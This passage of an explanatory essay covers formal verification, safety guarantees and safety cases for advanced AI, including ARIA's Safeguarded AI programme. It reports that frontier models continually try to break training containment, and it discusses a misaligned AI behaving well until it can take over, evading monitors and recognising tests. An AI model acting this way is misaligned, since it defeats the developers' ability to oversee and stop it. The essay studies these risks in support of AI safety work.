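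The main obstacle was structureless error, the small irregularities that remain after someone has explained the main pattern in a set of weights. These mostly cancel out when the model runs. A short proof can't examine them one by one, so it must assume the worst about each group, and these assumptions add up from one step to the next. A large language model has many layers, nobody has a complete account of its method, and most of its work, unlike picking the largest of four numbers, lacks an exact specification.

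### Soares's argument that testing is not enough

In 2015 Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out its research plan. He argued that extensive testing of an AI more capable than people would be essential but not sufficient. Developers would also need to understand how the system searches for solutions and why they should expect it to find only acceptable ones.

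In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to produce a circuit whose output oscillates. Human designers normally use capacitors for this, but one evolved design worked without them. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test but would have stopped working if moved away from that computer.

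Soares then imagined the same researchers testing their method on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant. They would probably have left out the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals, and no number of simulated tests would have revealed the danger. A proof about the simulated board would also have missed it, because the proof would have relied on the same list of features. Testing the real circuit in another room would have exposed the fault. Soares wanted researchers to understand the search method as well as run tests, but that understanding also has to include the physical effects that matter.

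*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), presents a stronger objection to relying on tests of a system that could overpower people. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it has a real chance to do so. Similarly, making a colleague the mock dictator of a town is a poor test of how he would rule a country, because the townspeople can still stop him. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing it could take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. They would therefore need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not test that theory in advance either.

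The strength of this argument depends partly on how abruptly the change comes. If abilities grow in small steps, each test covers conditions close to those that come next, and developers may notice problems while they can still correct them. Even then, there would be a first time that the AI could win, and a misaligned AI might behave well until that point. The supplement's conclusion is that people should stop trying to build such systems, rather than try to prove them safe.

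### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to get safety guarantees using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

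Suppose a small neural network controls how much water a pump adds to a tank each minute, up to 10 litres.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| World model | Each minute the level rises by what the pump adds and falls by what people use, which is between 0 and 5 litres |
| Safety specification | The level always stays between 10 and 90 litres |
| Verifier | Proves that whenever the level is in this range, it is still in the range a minute later |

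If the tank holds fewer than 15 litres, people may use 5, so the network must add at least 15 minus the current level. If the tank holds more than 80 litres, people may use none, so the network must add at most 90 minus the current level. Reluplex can prove limits like these on a network's output over a range of inputs. Together, the two limits make the safe range an invariant, as in Dijkstra's remainder program, so a level that starts in the range stays there for as long as the system runs.

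The proof concerns the small network in the tank, and it doesn't matter who designed that network. A large AI that nobody understands could propose both the controller and the proof. A simple program, sometimes called a gatekeeper, would check the proof and reject the controller if any step failed. This makes the proposal more practical, because the large AI itself wouldn't need to be verified, and no tool can verify a network the size of a frontier language model.

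For more complicated systems, the proof might be a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches a steady state, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. AI can search for a suitable function, and the checker only has to confirm that it always falls.

### Objections about the physical world and harm

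In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that people shouldn't expect strong guarantees against the AI threats they fear most. Like Fetzer, he stressed that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world. A model of a water tank may be good enough, but proving that an AI's actions will not cause an epidemic would require a very detailed model of human bodies and behaviour, and accurate data about their current state.

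The tank has the same problem on a small scale. If a pipe bursts and drains 20 litres a minute, the level will leave the safe range even though the proof contains no mistake. A world model cautious enough to cover the burst may make the guarantee impossible to obtain. If the designer changed the model to allow for this loss, no controller would pass, because the pump can add only 10 litres a minute.

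Supporters of the approach reply that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen. The tank's model sets only an upper limit, 5 litres a minute, on how much water people will use. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes models that can contain unknown probabilities as well as known ones. She also suggests a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system is running. If the tank's level fell by 12 litres in a minute, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and switch to a backup controller, which might close the outlet valve.

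Adding a monitor and a backup to the controller works well when the fault develops slowly and a safe fallback exists. The verifier can then prove that all three are safe together. This approach helps much less with harm that is invisible at first or can't be reversed, such as the release of a virus.

Ammann also cites evidence that proofs about a narrow part of a physical system can be valuable. In HACMS, an American defence research programme, engineers used verified software components, including the seL4 kernel, in real vehicles. The components withstood expert attackers' attempts to break into them, even on a crewed helicopter. The engineers got this benefit without modelling the weather or the pilot, but the proofs covered the software's security, not whether the helicopter would crash.

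Specifying harm is a separate difficulty. The tank's specification mentions only the water level, so it would allow the pump to fill the tank with poisoned water. Soares had raised a more basic version of this problem using diamond, which is much easier to define than harm. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter running a program whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Soares argued that nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep recognising them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles.

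One reply is to prove something narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser's software makes only sequences approved with a valid digital signature is an ordinary software problem, whereas proving that the synthesiser never makes anything harmful would require predicting the effects of every possible sequence. The narrower proof still leaves the biological judgement to whoever signs the approvals, and someone might find a way around the software. Dickson also stressed that people would have to keep inspecting a physical machine to know that it still matched its proof. Ammann lists as unsolved the related question of how someone who receives a proof can tell that it is about the system in front of them.

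Ammann's plan treats choosing a specification as partly a political problem. It calls for ways for the people affected to discuss which risks are acceptable, and for methods of combining their preferences. One possible specification limits how much an AI may increase the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but somebody still has to define harm.

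Dickson doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles in time. AI has since made proofs about software much easier to write, as Claude's work on open-source libraries shows. But he also described the difficulty of measuring the world and of defining harm in a way people accept, which faster proof-writing doesn't resolve.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, Dalrymple began a programme to try the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do useful work in places such as electricity grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper that checks its proofs.

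The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning. AI companies' general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he realised that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

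Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director. A second reason for the change, according to her May 2026 plan, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. In one of these, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

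The main application of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million and has awarded £22 million to eight new projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In the November 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for further proposals from teams that would use AI to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. A successful attack would show that the specification or the assumptions were incomplete.

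Work on the original idea continues in the programme's theory projects, though some of them have finished. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their goal as a set of languages for writing world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to develop its most important applications after that.

ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress, though critics might take the move as a sign that guarantees about the physical world were too hard. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the first large test will be in software, where specifications are easiest to write, so it will provide little evidence about Dickson's main objection.

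### Safety cases

AI companies are training powerful models now and cannot wait for proofs of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed working towards safety cases instead. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular risk is low enough. OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

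In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company applies this approach from training to public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break the containment. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

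These measures can serve as evidence for a claim such as "this model will not reach the internet during training". The argument would divide the claim into smaller ones: the software blocks every connection, the monitors notice attempts to get around the block, and staff can stop the model in time. Test results would support each smaller claim. People have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough and whether the list of smaller claims is complete.

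They also have to judge whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose tests suggest that the containment fails once in 100 serious attempts, and that the monitors miss one attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But a model skilled enough to break the containment may also know how to avoid the monitors, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Even the two separate figures are uncertain if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

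Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

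A safety case can include proofs. If one of ARIA's projects produced verified software for containing AI agents, a developer could replace some test results with a theorem that the software never opens a forbidden connection. The theorem would still depend on a model of the hardware, and the developer would need other evidence about what the AI might persuade staff to do.
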